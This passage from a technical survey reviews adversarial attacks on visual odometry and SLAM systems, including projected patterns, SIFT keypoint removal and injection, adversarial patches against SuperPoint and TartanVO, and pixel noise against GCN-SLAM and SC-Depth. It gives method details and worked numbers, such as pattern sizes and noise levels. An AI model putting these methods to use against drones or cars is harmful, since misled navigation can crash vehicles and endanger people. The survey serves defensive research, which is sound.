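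In the first experiments, the camera stood still for 30 seconds in front of the video. The table gives the estimated displacement in metres that the study reports for the fractal pattern. "Lost" means tracking failed partway through.

| Distance to screen | Share of view in simulation | Simulation | Real camera, noon | Real camera: displacement × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 103% | 124.7 | 231.1 | 185 |
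| 0.9 m | 81% | 114.9 | 204.1 | 184 |
| 1.0 m | 66% | 96.8 | 199.8 | 200 |
| 1.1 m | 54% | 81.0 | 176.9 | 195 |
| 1.2 m | 46% | 12.7 (lost) | 162.2 | 195 |
| 1.3 m | 39% | 18.3 (lost) | 152.3 | 198 |

The largest displacement, 252 metres, came from the artistic pattern at night. Ebine and colleagues conclude that the attack weakens when the screen fills less than about half of the view. The simulation with the fractal pattern supports this conclusion, which also fits the majority rule for outliers. The results for the artistic pattern fit less well. It still caused a displacement of 92.6 metres at 46% coverage, and tracking failed partway through at both 39% and 103%, where the screen filled the whole view. The boundary probably depends on how many corners the rest of the scene provides as well as on the screen's area.

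The reported displacements are probably not in metres. If they were, they should have been about the same at every distance, because the pattern presumably moved across the screen at the same speed. Instead, the displacement fell as the distance grew, and the product of the two stayed nearly constant. A single-camera system would produce this result if it used the distance to the scene at start-up as its unit of length. In true metres, 252 metres in 30 seconds would mean that the pattern moved 28 cm between images, or about a quarter of the view at a distance of 0.8 metres, which ORB-SLAM3 could hardly have tracked. The result shows a large false motion, but the number is not comparable with the errors of the car or the robot.

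Ebine and colleagues then simulated a drone in a warehouse, set to fly 3 metres above the ground towards a screen 60 metres away. The video on the screen moved downwards, so the drone appeared to rise, and its controller lowered it to compensate. Larger screens caused larger errors. With a screen 9 metres high and 12 metres wide, the drone finished about 70 metres below its starting height, although the study's conclusion gives approximately 60.

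A drone flying 3 metres above a real floor would crash long before the error grew that large, so the direction of the error matters more than its size. The simulation also had simplified flight dynamics, no inertial sensor, and a controller that the researchers say is not widely adopted. They add that in the current set-up the drone has to come within about a metre of the projection, which limits the attack to particular places. They present the study as work in progress.

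### What the tests show about RANSAC and bundle adjustment

None of these studies switched off one check at a time or recorded how many false matches each check removed. They measured the error of the whole system, so any conclusion about a particular check is an inference from how the systems work.

False loops are the most informative case for RANSAC. When ORB-SLAM checks a possible loop, it runs RANSAC on descriptors that have already passed a strict filter and then applies further tests, but copied objects still get through. The moving picture shows the same weakness at the start of a map, where RANSAC selects the screen's motion if most of the matches lie on the screen. AoR is less informative about RANSAC because ORB-SLAM doesn't use it in ordinary tracking. The AoR posters mainly had to get past the predicted position, the Huber cost and the chi-square test.

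Bundle adjustment protects the system as long as enough true points remain in the map, so Xu and colleagues looked for long gaps between keyframes and scenes in which one object could cover most of the points. Once false points or a false loop are in the map, the same optimisation helps the attacker. ORB-SLAM2 adjusts its keyframes and points to fit any loop it accepts, so a false loop distorts parts of the map that the attacker never touched.

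The checks make attacks more demanding. Randomly altered pixels had no effect, unadapted posters had little, and a small moving picture often made the system lose tracking instead of estimating a smooth false path. Successful attackers usually had a recording of the place, a scene with few other corners, or a surface that filled much of the view. These experiments tested only classical systems, so they can't show whether attacks on learned systems require as much preparation.

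## Attacks on keypoint detectors and descriptors

The studies of posters, whiteboards and projectors measured whole SLAM systems, so their results don't separate the weaknesses of the feature step from those of the checks that follow it. Other researchers have attacked the feature step itself, in both hand-designed methods and neural networks. Their work helps answer whether hand-designed features are harder to attack than learned ones.

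### Four aims

An attacker can do four different things to the feature step, and each harms odometry in its own way.

| Aim | Effect on the odometry | What the attacker has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress keypoints | Fewer matches, then lost tracking | Remove nearly all usable points |
| Create false keypoints | False points take places from real ones | Fill much of the keypoint budget |
| Break true matches | Fewer matches, then lost tracking | Alter descriptors or move keypoints in image after image |
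| Create false matches | A wrong motion | Make the false matches agree with each other |

ORB-SLAM3 enters its "visually lost" state when it tracks fewer than 15 map points. If it is tracking 300, an attacker who only suppresses keypoints or breaks matches must eliminate at least 286 to trigger that state. The attacker doesn't need to coordinate these losses. Creating false matches may take fewer changes, but the matches must agree on one motion to pass the geometric checks.

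### Removing and adding SIFT keypoints

Much of the work on attacking hand-designed features comes from image forensics. In a copy-move forgery, someone copies part of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same one, for example to hide an object. Forensic programs detect this by matching an image's keypoints with each other. Many use SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a hand-designed method that David Lowe described in 2004.

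SIFT blurs the image by different amounts, subtracts neighbouring versions and looks for local maxima and minima in the differences. It discards candidates that have low contrast or lie too close to an edge. It then finds the dominant direction of the brightness gradient around each remaining point and describes the surroundings relative to that direction with 128 numbers, one for each of eight gradient directions in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid.

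The two thresholds are SIFT's main weakness, according to Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013), in *Counter-forensics of SIFT-based copy-move detection by means of keypoint classification*. A small local change can push a real keypoint below a threshold or lift a false one above it. Their method sorts keypoints by the brightness histogram of the surrounding 32 × 32 pixels, because flat areas, edges and noisy textures respond to different treatments. It then changes only the central 8 × 8 pixels, in repeated rounds:

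- Light blurring removes the weaker keypoints. The blur uses a 3 × 3 window and leaves an isolated bright pixel with about a third of its contrast.
- In flat or noisy areas, the program blends in a similar-looking patch that contains no keypoint.
- On edges, it computes the least visible change that lowers the contrast below SIFT's threshold.

Amerini and colleagues report that the attack disabled a leading copy-move detector and also worked on other implementations of SIFT. They add that attacking SIFT is not trivial, since most earlier attacks visibly degraded the picture and removing one keypoint can create another beside it.

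A textured picture with no keypoints looks suspicious, so the same group also studied how to add false ones. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) compares five tools for this, including methods that raise local contrast, and removes any added keypoints that match the original image. The best tool produced a forgery that the detector missed and that showed no obvious lack of keypoints. In a related test, *SIFT keypoint removal and injection for countering matching-based image forensics* (Amerini, Barni and colleagues, 2013) found the picture quality comparable to the original's. But *Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (Costanzo, Amerini and colleagues, 2014) presented detectors that expose both removal and injection.

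An attacker can also leave keypoints in place but stop them from matching. *SIFT Match Removal and Keypoint Preservation Through Dominant Orientation Shift*, by Caldelli, Amerini and Costanzo, does this by changing the dominant direction that SIFT assigns to a point. Because SIFT measures the descriptor relative to that direction, a shift of 45 degrees moves every gradient into the neighbouring bin and also rotates the grid of cells. ORB also rotates its brightness comparisons to the corner's orientation, so its descriptors depend on orientation in a similar way.

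SIFT is therefore open to the first three aims, but the forger has advantages that someone attacking a vehicle lacks. The forger edits a single finished picture with no time limit and knows that the detector will see exactly the saved pixels. A drone's camera records 30 images a second from changing viewpoints. Deleting a keypoint from one image removes only one observation, and the tracker looks for the same map point again in the next image. Blur and resampling would also probably erase changes of a few pixels in a printed version.

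### Making two unrelated photographs match

The fourth aim, producing false matches that agree with each other, is the most dangerous for odometry. *Kornia* (Riba, Mishkin and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated it on SIFT descriptors. Kornia is a software library of classical image-processing operations that a program can compute gradients through, as it would through a neural network.

The demonstration starts with two photographs that don't match and a homography $H$ that the attacker has chosen. Gradient descent then changes both photographs to minimise

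$$L = L_{loc} + \alpha L_{desc} + \beta L_{reg}$$

with

$$L_{loc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (p_1 - Hp_2)^2, \qquad L_{desc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left(1 + d(D_1, D_2) - d(D_1, D_{neg})\right)$$

The location term $L_{loc}$ moves keypoints $p_1$ and $p_2$ to positions that correspond under $H$. The descriptor term $L_{desc}$ makes the descriptors $D_1$ and $D_2$ of such a pair more alike and pushes $D_1$ away from $D_{neg}$, the descriptor most similar to it from a different point. The last term, $L_{reg}$, limits changes to the photographs by penalizing the average squared change to the pixels.

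The resulting matches survived RANSAC, as expected for a consensus method, because the attacker built them all to fit the same homography. The descriptor term also helps the matches pass a ratio test by widening the gap between the best candidate and the next one.

The example shows that an attacker can compute gradients through a hand-designed feature. SIFT descriptors are built from sums of brightness gradients, which change smoothly with the pixels. Selecting local maxima is a hard decision, so the library uses a soft version instead.

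The demonstration is limited evidence about odometry. Riba and colleagues show one pair of photographs, give no success rate, and describe the changes as "not quite imperceptible". Their attacker also had full knowledge of the method and altered both images. Against a SLAM system with an existing map, an attacker could change only the new image, and the matches would have to fall near their predicted positions.

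*SIFT-Graph* (2025), a defence against adversarial images, gives a more optimistic account of hand-designed descriptors. It describes SIFT descriptors as relatively stable under small changes as long as the keypoint stays close to its original position. However, its illustration uses Gaussian noise rather than an adversarial perturbation, and an attacker can directly try to move the keypoint, as the location term does.

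### FAST and ORB

Kornia doesn't extend the demonstration to ORB. *A Survey on Kornia* (Riba, Shi and colleagues, 2020) lists Harris and Shi-Tomasi corners among the classical detectors, but not FAST, and its only classical descriptor is SIFT. The survey also cites *Adversarial examples for handcrafted features* (Anjum, Ali and Hussain, 2019), which destroyed the matching between pairs of images by placing noisy patches where the detector responds most strongly.

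An attacker could treat ORB's brightness comparisons in the same way as SIFT's hard decisions, by replacing each one with a steep but smooth curve during the calculation:

$$b_i \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(I(y_i) - I(x_i))}}$$

For a small $k$, the smooth approximation of ORB's brightness comparisons has a usable gradient wherever the two brightness values are close, and the attacker can check the result on the real descriptor afterwards. Two unrelated ORB descriptors differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, so bringing them within a matching limit of 50 means changing at least about 78 bits. A faint perturbation can do that more easily on a plain wall than on a high-contrast poster.

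False corners are much easier to produce and don't require a gradient. Moving each pixel of a blank grey wall up or down at random by 13 levels ($\epsilon = 0.05$) creates enough contrast for FAST. The chance that at least nine consecutive pixels on the 16-pixel circle differ enough from the centre is about 1.6%. If the wall filled a 640 × 480 image, about 4,800 pixels would pass the test, whereas ORB-SLAM keeps only about 1,000 corners.

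These corners would rarely match anything, because new noise in the next image gives them new descriptors, but they still count toward the keypoint limit. If a blank wall fills half of the image and the program spreads its keypoints evenly, about half of them could fall on noise. The calculation ignores the blurring at ORB's coarser scales and the conversion from colour to grey. Both weaken the noise, so the real numbers would be lower.

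### How SuperPoint finds keypoints

DeTone, Malisiewicz and Rabinovich introduced the neural network SuperPoint in 2018, and many systems use it in place of hand-designed features. One shared part of the network processes the image, and two other parts use its output.

The detector part divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which makes 4,800 blocks in a 640 × 480 image. For each block it chooses among 65 answers: one of the 64 pixel positions, or "no keypoint" (the "dustbin" class). If $z_k$ is the network's score for answer $k$, its probability is

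$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{65} e^{z_j}}$$

The descriptor part outputs 256 numbers for each block. Matching compares these numbers much as it compares ORB's 256 bits, but the numbers vary continuously. An attacker who has the network's parameters can therefore compute how each pixel affects both the choice of keypoint and its description, without having to approximate any hard decisions.

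### Two patches that match each other

Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, attacked SuperPoint with two patches in the same scene, aiming to make keypoints on patch A in one view match keypoints on patch B in another.

Pao and colleagues distort the shape of patch B so that it looks from the second viewpoint the way patch A looked from the first, much as road painters stretch letters to look normal from the driver's seat. Because the camera has moved, patch A now looks different, and the matcher finds a closer match for its original appearance on patch B. The attack doesn't rely on anything specific to neural networks.

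Pao and colleagues filled the patches with different patterns, including a chessboard with cells of 8 × 8 pixels. SuperPoint readily finds keypoints where four cells meet, partly because its developers first trained it on similar synthetic images. Two other patterns were computed with gradient steps through SuperPoint. The first was meant to favour a chosen pixel position in each block, and the second to move blocks away from "no keypoint". The printed formulas have the wrong sign for this, but the second pattern attracted more keypoints than the chessboard, so the software probably used the right sign. All of these patterns target the detector, and none directly changes the descriptors.

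The researchers inserted the patches digitally into photographs of 59 scenes from HPatches, a standard test set. Each scene has a reference photograph and five others from different viewpoints. The researchers matched keypoints by nearest neighbour, estimated the homography with RANSAC, and measured how often the estimate placed an image corner within 3 pixels of its correct position. Without patches, this happened 51% of the time.

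| Width of the patch | Chessboard | Pattern favouring a chosen position | Pattern avoiding "no keypoint" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| 128 pixels | 39% | 51% | 48% |
| 256 pixels | 13% | 51% | 46% |

The simple chessboard did more harm than the patterns computed from the network. The best result at 128 pixels, 33%, came from a chessboard refined by gradient steps.

These patches are large. Two patches 128 pixels wide cover about 11% of a 640 × 480 image, and two 256 pixels wide cover 43%. With the camera from the earlier examples, a patch 128 pixels wide corresponds to a 1.4-metre print seen from 5 metres. Smaller patches had almost no effect on the homography, which Pao and colleagues attribute to the small share of keypoints that fell on them.

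At 256 pixels, accuracy was 13% with the chessboard and 51% with the pattern favouring a chosen position, which had no effect. Both patterns covered the same amount of the scene. Each attracted 18 to 20% of the keypoints, and over 70% of these matched the wrong patch, so neither the area covered nor the number of false matches explains the damage. The junctions of a chessboard have very precise positions, so its false matches may agree closely enough to win the RANSAC vote, while those on the other pattern may be more scattered. Pao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

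The attack also depends on the pattern's size in the image. Chessboards designed at half or double the width and then scaled to 128 pixels left accuracy at 51%. A poster doubles in size in the image as a car approaches from 10 metres to 5, so a chessboard would work for only part of the approach.

### The same patches on SIFT

Pao and colleagues then tried the two most effective patterns on SIFT, without redesigning them.

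| Feature method | No patches | Chessboard | Refined chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint | 51% | 39% | 33% |
| SIFT | 59% | 54% | 55% |

On the same altered images, the hand-designed SIFT lost 4 or 5 percentage points, while the learned SuperPoint lost 12 and 18. With only 59 scenes, a loss as small as SIFT's may partly reflect chance.

But the test favours SIFT, because the researchers chose the chessboard for SuperPoint's response to it and refined it using SuperPoint's parameters. The refined version attracted 20% of SuperPoint's keypoints and only 2% of SIFT's. A fair test would also try patches designed for SIFT on SuperPoint. FAST's response also depends heavily on the pattern. It found no corners on a checkerboard in the tests of the moving picture by Ebine and colleagues, but the dots used by Chen and colleagues suit it well.

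Odometry systems that match keypoints differently may react differently to the attack. Pao and colleagues compared keypoints across the whole image and from clearly different viewpoints, which resembles loop closure. In ordinary tracking, ORB-SLAM searches only near the predicted position, where the second patch usually isn't. The viewpoint also barely changes between consecutive images, so patch A looks nearly the same in both.

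The researchers want patterns that work over a wider range of sizes and with smaller patches, preferably one instead of two. They acknowledge that they didn't test learned matchers such as SuperGlue and LightGlue, which replace nearest-neighbour search. They also note that copy-move forgery detectors might find the patches, since one is a distorted copy of the other.

### Classifier noise against GCN-SLAM

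Gkeka and colleagues measured how an attack on a learned detector affects a complete system. GCNv2, the detector in GCN-SLAM, outputs binary descriptors in the same format as ORB's, so it can replace ORB inside ORB-SLAM2. The tests used a camera that also records depth.

The attacker doesn't have access to GCNv2, so they compute an FGSM perturbation of size $\epsilon$ on InceptionResNetV2, an image classifier, using no information about keypoints or motion. They then feed the altered image to GCN-SLAM.

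The table gives the share of frames without tracking, followed by the average trajectory error in metres.

| Recording | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ | $\epsilon = 0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 (turning camera) | 0%, 0.21 | 75.7%, 0.30 | 75.8%, 0.39 | 76.6%, 0.72 |
| fr1_floor | 14.0%, 0.33 | 14.7%, 0.35 | 26.8%, 0.47 | 45.2%, 0.67 |
| fr1_room | 0%, 0.16 | 0%, 0.52 | 38.5%, 0.63 | 39.1%, 0.67 |
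| fr1_desk2 | 0.2%, 0.04 | 0%, 0.06 | 0.6%, 0.07 | 96.0%, 0.97 |
| fr1_desk | 0%, 0.02 | 0%, 0.03 | 0%, 0.04 | 0%, 0.14 |

The result for fr1_room at $\epsilon = 0.05$ may be the most worrying, because the error more than tripled while the system still tracked every frame, so nothing signalled a problem.

Gkeka and colleagues found that before the attack, the keypoints lay mostly on the outlines of objects. The noise weakened these points and created clusters of contrast in flat areas, so the keypoints scattered irregularly and differently in each image. In terms of the four aims, the attack creates false keypoints and breaks true matches, but it doesn't make false matches agree. This fits the results, since the system often lost tracking but the attack never steered it along a chosen path in the experiments.

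The scenes differ in how many matches they can lose before tracking fails. If a crowded desk provides 300 matches and the noise removes 80% of them, 60 remain. On a bare floor with 60 matches, the same loss leaves 12, too few for a system that needs 15. A turning camera also constantly needs new map points, while the camera at the desk keeps seeing points that the map already holds. ORB-SLAM removes new points that the tracker can't find often enough, and noise that keeps moving the keypoints probably makes many new points fail that test.

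### How much of the damage is chance

The share of lost frames depends heavily on when tracking fails, so it is not a reliable measure of the attack's strength. For fr1_360, it stays at about 76% while $\epsilon$ grows sixfold, which suggests that tracking failed at about the same difficult moment each time and did not recover for a long stretch. In fr1_room at $\epsilon = 0.10$, the system couldn't estimate a pose for the last 521 frames. ORB-SLAM3, which can start a new map, might lose far fewer frames under the same noise.

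Some variants of the attack gave erratic results. When Gkeka and colleagues perturbed only the regions where an object detector had found something, GCN-SLAM lost 91.9% of fr1_desk2 at $\epsilon = 0.005$, a change of about one grey level, but none at $\epsilon = 0.05$ or 0.10. Under the same variant, it lost 75.8% of fr1_360 at $\epsilon = 0.15$ and none at 0.30. Noise on every image of fr1_360 stopped tracking for most of the recording, but noise on every second image did not. The clean images in between may have given the tracker enough matches to continue.

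Such reversals suggest that small differences between runs can determine whether tracking fails. Mur-Artal and colleagues reported the median of five runs when they tested ORB-SLAM, whereas Gkeka and colleagues report one result per setting.

Another variant perturbed an image only if GCN-SLAM had taken longer than usual to process the previous one, on the theory that the system was then already under strain. On fr1_room at $\epsilon = 0.10$, perturbing 39% of the images caused an average error of 0.61 metres, compared with 0.63 metres from perturbing all of them. But this attacker must be able to observe the program's processing time, which is more access than one would expect from the label "black-box".

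DXSLAM, another system with a learned detector, was also tested with the noise. At $\epsilon = 0.05$ it lost 95.7% of the frames in fr1_360, compared with 9.3% on clean images. On fr1_floor the loss rose from 12.8% to 35.6%, and at $\epsilon = 0.30$ it reached 100%. The results for the other recordings are hard to interpret because DXSLAM tracked those poorly even without an attack. On fr1_room, for example, it lost 51.7% of frames on clean images but only 15.8% at $\epsilon = 0.05$.

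### Noise in the depth images

Perturbing the depth images caused the worst failure, in which GCN-SLAM estimated no poses, whether or not the colour images were also perturbed.

ORB-SLAM2 uses a point's depth $d$ to calculate where a second, imaginary camera would have seen it:

$$u_R = u - \frac{f\,b}{d}$$

Here $u$ is the point's horizontal pixel position, $f$ the focal length and $b$ the distance between the real and the imaginary camera. With $f = 500$ pixels and $b = 8$ cm, a point 2 metres away shifts by 20 pixels. If noise makes the depth 10% too large, the computed shift is 18.2 pixels. This 1.8-pixel error is close to the threshold for rejecting a match, and it changes with new noise in the next image. The depth also fixes the point's position in the map, so a wrong depth makes later matches worse.

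This attack bypasses the learned detector, which takes only the colour image as input, and affects the classical back end. The same noise would presumably harm an ORB-SLAM2 system with ORB features. It is unclear how much of the failure the adversarial pattern caused, because Gkeka and colleagues don't explain how they prepared depth images for a classifier designed for colour photographs, and a conversion that changed the depth scale could stop tracking by itself. The attack doesn't apply to a system with only an ordinary camera and an inertial sensor, which has no depth image.

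### The missing run with ORB

The GCN-SLAM study includes no run of ORB-SLAM2 on the same perturbed images, so it can't show whether GCNv2 degraded because it is a neural network or because the noise would have disturbed any detector. The blank-wall calculation makes the second explanation plausible, since even random changes of 13 grey levels can produce FAST corners.

Other results in the study also suggest that the damage does not depend on a weakness particular to neural networks. The outcome was similar whether the noise came from InceptionResNetV2, MobileNetV2 or DenseNet, and whether the attack was FGSM or PGD. These choices would probably matter more if the damage depended on such a weakness. An attack that pushed every image towards the same wrong label did less harm than one that chose a new label for each image. This suggests that noise hurts tracking when it changes from image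 to image, as random noise does. The study has no run with random noise of the same strength either.

Researchers have studied how well attacks transfer between neural networks, but know less about transfer from networks to hand-designed features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) describe that question as unexplored. They study image classification, so their results would not show how ORB behaves in a SLAM system.

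The missing control would be easy to run because GCNv2 and ORB feed the same kind of descriptor into the same back end, and the perturbed images already exist. Running both detectors several times on each set of images (clean, with random noise, and attacked) would separate the effect of the detector from the effects of noise and chance.

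## Attacks on odometry networks

Unlike GCN-SLAM, TartanVO has no classical back end that could reject bad matches. The main evidence on attacks against TartanVO comes from the patch study by Nemcovsky and colleagues, who had white-box access to the network.

### One pattern for a whole flight

Because a fixed patch has to work from every viewpoint, Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised its pattern for the effect on the whole path.

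They rendered each image of a flight twice, with the board at its darkest ($I^0_t$) and at its brightest ($I^1_t$). A homography $H_t$ then warps the pattern $P$ to the way the flat board looks from the camera's position in image $t$:

$$I^P_t = H_t(P)\,(I^1_t - I^0_t) + I^0_t$$

The image shows the dark board where the pattern is 0 and the bright board where it is 1, so shadows and lighting stay realistic. The program can also use the formula to compute how each point of the pattern changes each image.

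TartanVO then estimates the motion between each pair of consecutive images. The program chains these motions together and measures how far the estimated end position lies from the true one:

$$\ell = \left\| q\left(\prod_{t}\hat\delta_t\right) - q\left(\prod_{t}\delta_t\right) \right\|$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the true motion from image $t$ to the next, $\hat\delta_t$ is TartanVO's estimate, and $q$ extracts the position. Because the motions are chained, the optimisation favours errors that add up across images rather than errors that are large in a single image.

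Nemcovsky and colleagues also summed this loss over shorter stretches of each flight. Using only stretches that begin at the start of the flight gave the best patches for known flights, while using stretches from anywhere gave the best patches for new ones.

PGD improved the pattern in 100 steps. Only the board's size and its range of brightness limited the attack.

An attacker can optimise a pattern for a single flight, or add up the gradients from many flights to get one universal pattern. The universal pattern requires less knowledge, because the attacker only needs to know roughly where vehicles will fly, rather than where the camera will be in every image.

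### Results in simulation

The simulated scene was a city with a square board, 30 metres wide, on the side of a building. One hundred flights began at ten starting points about 50 metres from the board, and each covered 10 metres in 60 images. To test a universal patch on new flights, the researchers optimised it on flights from eight starting points, chose the best version using flights from a ninth, and tested that version on flights from the tenth. They repeated this until they had tested on every starting point.

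The table gives the distance between the estimated and true end positions as a percentage of the distance flown. The figures without an attack follow from the published ratios.

| Test | Average share of image | No attack | Patch for one flight | Universal patch, known flights | Universal patch, new flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 30 m board | 22.2% | 26% | 103% | 80% | 61% |
| Simulation, 22.5 m board | 10.2% | 26% | not given | not given | 48% |
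| Simulation, 18.75 m board | 7.5% | 26% | not given | not given | 31% |
| Recorded drone images | 8.8% | 15% | 34% | 22% | 19% |

On new flights, the universal patch raised the error to 2.37 times its value without an attack. A scrambled version of the best universal patch, with the same colours in the same proportions, slightly lowered the error, as the random patterns did. The damage therefore came from how the colours were arranged.

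Even without an attack, TartanVO's error was high at 26%, or 2.6 metres after 10 metres of flight, although Nemcovsky and colleagues gave it the true length of every step. They argue that a vehicle can usually estimate this length from its speed.

Supplying the true length also limits what the attack can do. TartanVO can't conclude that the drone has slowed down or stopped, so the patch can only falsify its direction and rotation. If the estimated direction were wrong by a constant angle $\theta$ on a straight flight of length $L$, the end position would be off by

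$$2L\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

By this measure, the error without an attack corresponds to a direction error of 15 degrees. The universal patch raises the error to 36 degrees and the patch for a single flight to 62 degrees. If a system had to estimate its own speed from the images, an attacker could target that estimate too.

The comparison without an attack also used the dark board, not the building's ordinary wall. The board is blank and hides 22% of the scene, which may itself have increased the error. Using the ordinary wall might have lowered that error and raised the ratio above 2.37.

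The "new flights" differed only in their starting points. Every flight used the same city, building and board, so the test shows that a patch can work from slightly different directions, but not that it would work on another street.

The patch's effect depended strongly on its size. It added 35 percentage points to the error when it covered 22.2% of the image, 22 points at 10.2% and 5 points at 7.5%. At the smallest size, the error was 1.2 times the error without an attack.

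A 3-metre-wide board would cover 22% of the image from about 4.5 metres away, but a drone flying towards it at 5 metres per second would reach it in less than a second. The 30-metre board stayed at a useful size in the image for the whole two-second flight because it was much farther away. An attacker with an ordinary poster would have to place it where vehicles fly slowly or hover.

### When the drone steers by the estimate

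In the tests above, the camera followed a fixed path regardless of TartanVO's estimates. Nemcovsky and colleagues also simulated ten 45-metre flights in which the drone used those estimates to steer towards a target near the board. With the best universal patch, the error reached 71% of the distance, 1.12 times the error without an attack.

Without an attack, the error was about 63%, or 28 metres after 45 metres of flight, and the patch added about 3.5 metres. A drone 28 metres off course could already hit a building, so this test provides little evidence of how dangerous the patch is. The added error may also be partly due to chance, since it is small and the test included only ten flights.

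Using a dark board for comparison probably made matters worse here. With the camera's 80-degree field of view, a 30-metre board fills the image from about 18 metres away. If the drone flew towards the board and kept facing it, TartanVO received images of almost nothing but a dark surface in the last part of a flight without an attack. In the same part of an attacked flight, the patch provided texture, although misleading texture.

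The patterns were also optimised for views from 40 to 50 metres, and the drone came much closer. An attacker who optimised a pattern for the drone's whole approach might do better. The closed-loop result is therefore weak evidence that the attack works, but it is not good evidence that steering makes a vehicle safer.

### Real camera images with a digital patch

For the second data set, the researchers flew a small DJI Tello drone in an indoor arena, where a motion-capture system recorded its true path. The 48 flights were only 1.56 metres long on average, at about 1 metre per second, and started 7.2 metres from a screen.

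Nemcovsky and colleagues added the patch to the images digitally after capture instead of printing it. They located the screen in each image from four printed markers. To imitate a print, they used the markers' black and white areas to estimate how dark ink and how bright paper would look, and they adjusted the pattern to the lighting in the image.

This keeps the real room, camera motion and blur in the surroundings. It leaves out glare, errors in printed colour, and the camera's blurring of the patch, all of which could weaken a fine pattern. The result therefore supports the claim that TartanVO is vulnerable on real images too, but the effect of a printed patch remains untested.

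The errors are small. Without an attack, TartanVO was 23 cm off at the end of the flight. The universal patch increased this to 30 cm on new flights, and a patch made for the specific flight increased it to 53 cm. The errors might keep growing over a longer flight, but the study can't show that.

The published dimensions of the patch don't match its published share of the image. A rectangle of 1.92 by 1.24 metres, seen from 7.2 metres with the stated field of view, covers about 2% of the image, and about 3.5% after the drone has flown 1.56 metres towards it, but the study reports an average of 8.8%. If 8.8% is right, the result is consistent with the simulation, where the effect was a little smaller at 7.5% and clearly larger at 10.2%. If the dimensions are right, the patch did noticeable harm at a size not tested in simulation.

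### Changing every pixel slightly

Earlier in 2022, Chawla, Varma and colleagues had attacked SC-Depth, a different kind of odometry network, with faint changes to the whole image (*Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*). SC-Depth consists of two networks. One estimates the depth of every pixel in a single image, and the other estimates the motion between two consecutive images.

The two networks train together without ground-truth depth or motion. The training program uses both outputs to reconstruct one image from the other, and the main training loss is the difference between the reconstruction and the real image.

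Chawla and colleagues used PGD on two recordings from the KITTI driving dataset. They tested an untargeted attack, which increases the training loss, and three targeted attacks. They designed the targeted attacks to make the network estimate a turn in the opposite direction (reversed yaw), backward instead of forward motion, or the exact reverse of the whole motion.

The table shows how many times larger the error became for each recording. These errors are in the motion between two consecutive images, so they aren't comparable with the accumulated errors in the TartanVO study. The limit $\epsilon$ is in grey levels out of 255.

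| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 16 | 2.5 and 3.2 | 3.1 and 3.3 |
| Reversed yaw | 1 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 5.1 and 4.7 |
| Reversed yaw | 4 | 4.8 and 5.8 | 18.5 and 17.8 |
| Backward motion | 4 | 2.2 and 2.3 | 3.7 and 3.2 |
| Whole motion reversed | 4 | 1.5 and 3.1 | 8.4 and 7.8 |

The perturbations were faint. The strongest targeted attack changed each pixel value by at most 4 levels, whereas the attack that made GCN-SLAM lose most of one recording at $\epsilon = 0.05$ allowed changes of up to about 13 levels. The reversed-yaw attack put loops into the estimated path even with a change of one level.

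In the chart of the untargeted attack, errors at roughly three times their clean values are only about 0.3 metres and 0.3 degrees per image pair. The clean rotation error is therefore at most about 0.1 degrees, and an 18-fold increase brings it to at most about 1.8 degrees. At ten images per second, a 1.8-degree error that was always in the same direction would turn the car's estimated heading through a full circle every 20 seconds.

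The backward-motion attack had much less effect. A car travelling at 10 metres per second moves one metre between images, so an estimate of equal backward motion would be wrong by two metres. The actual translation error, read from the same chart, was only about 0.2 metres, so the network apparently still estimated forward motion. Chawla and colleagues conclude that this target is harder to reach than a false turn. This is likely because cars in the training recordings almost always drive forward, so the network learned to expect it.

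The results show that an attacker can cause large errors, but they are weaker evidence that the attacker can control them. The study reports the size of the errors but not how close the estimates came to the intended motion. As printed, its formulas would also push the estimate away from the target, although the software may have used the right sign.

The experiment assumes an attacker with unusually good access, who computes a new perturbation for each pair of images. Each image belongs to two pairs, so the network receives two differently altered versions of it. Someone who tampers with a camera's output can deliver only one version of each image, so the attack as tested requires access to the network's input inside the vehicle's computer. An attack on the camera's output would need a single perturbation for each image that works in both pairs.

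### Transfer to other networks

Chawla and colleagues fed the adversarial images they had computed using SC-Depth to two other motion networks at $\epsilon = 4$. G2S has a similar architecture to SC-Depth but learns scale from satellite positioning during training. MT-SfMLearner uses a transformer, which is larger and quite different.

The untargeted perturbations did not transfer. The targeted ones increased the drift of both networks, but the estimated paths kept their general shape. An attacker who doesn't know the network would therefore do less harm, at least at this perturbation strength. The study shows these results only as plotted paths, so it is unclear how much the drift increased.

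Transfer between SC-Depth's own two networks was even weaker. Images computed against either the motion network or the depth network raised the other's error by no more than 4%. This is surprising, since the two networks had trained together on the same loss, and it suggests a possible check, described later in this section.

In discussing these studies, Gkeka and colleagues note that motion networks are only one part of a SLAM system. TartanVO and SC-Depth keep no map and close no loops, so they can't correct a false motion estimate afterwards.

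### Newer systems

DROID-SLAM and DPVO have a way to correct false motions because they run bundle adjustment on learned matches. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack on either as a complete system, or on MASt3R-SLAM or VGGT-SLAM. This is a serious gap because these are the learned systems with the best results on ordinary recordings.

The method of Nemcovsky and colleagues should in principle work on DROID-SLAM and DPVO, because the differentiable bundle adjustment in both systems supplies the gradient the method needs. For MASt3R-SLAM and VGGT-SLAM, there is some indirect evidence from attacks on the 3D reconstruction networks they use, or on close relatives of those networks.

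In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, the network in VGGT-SLAM. They trained a second network, MVAP-G, to produce a faint perturbation for every image of a scene in a single pass. Each image's perturbation depends on all the other images, so that the perturbations work together.

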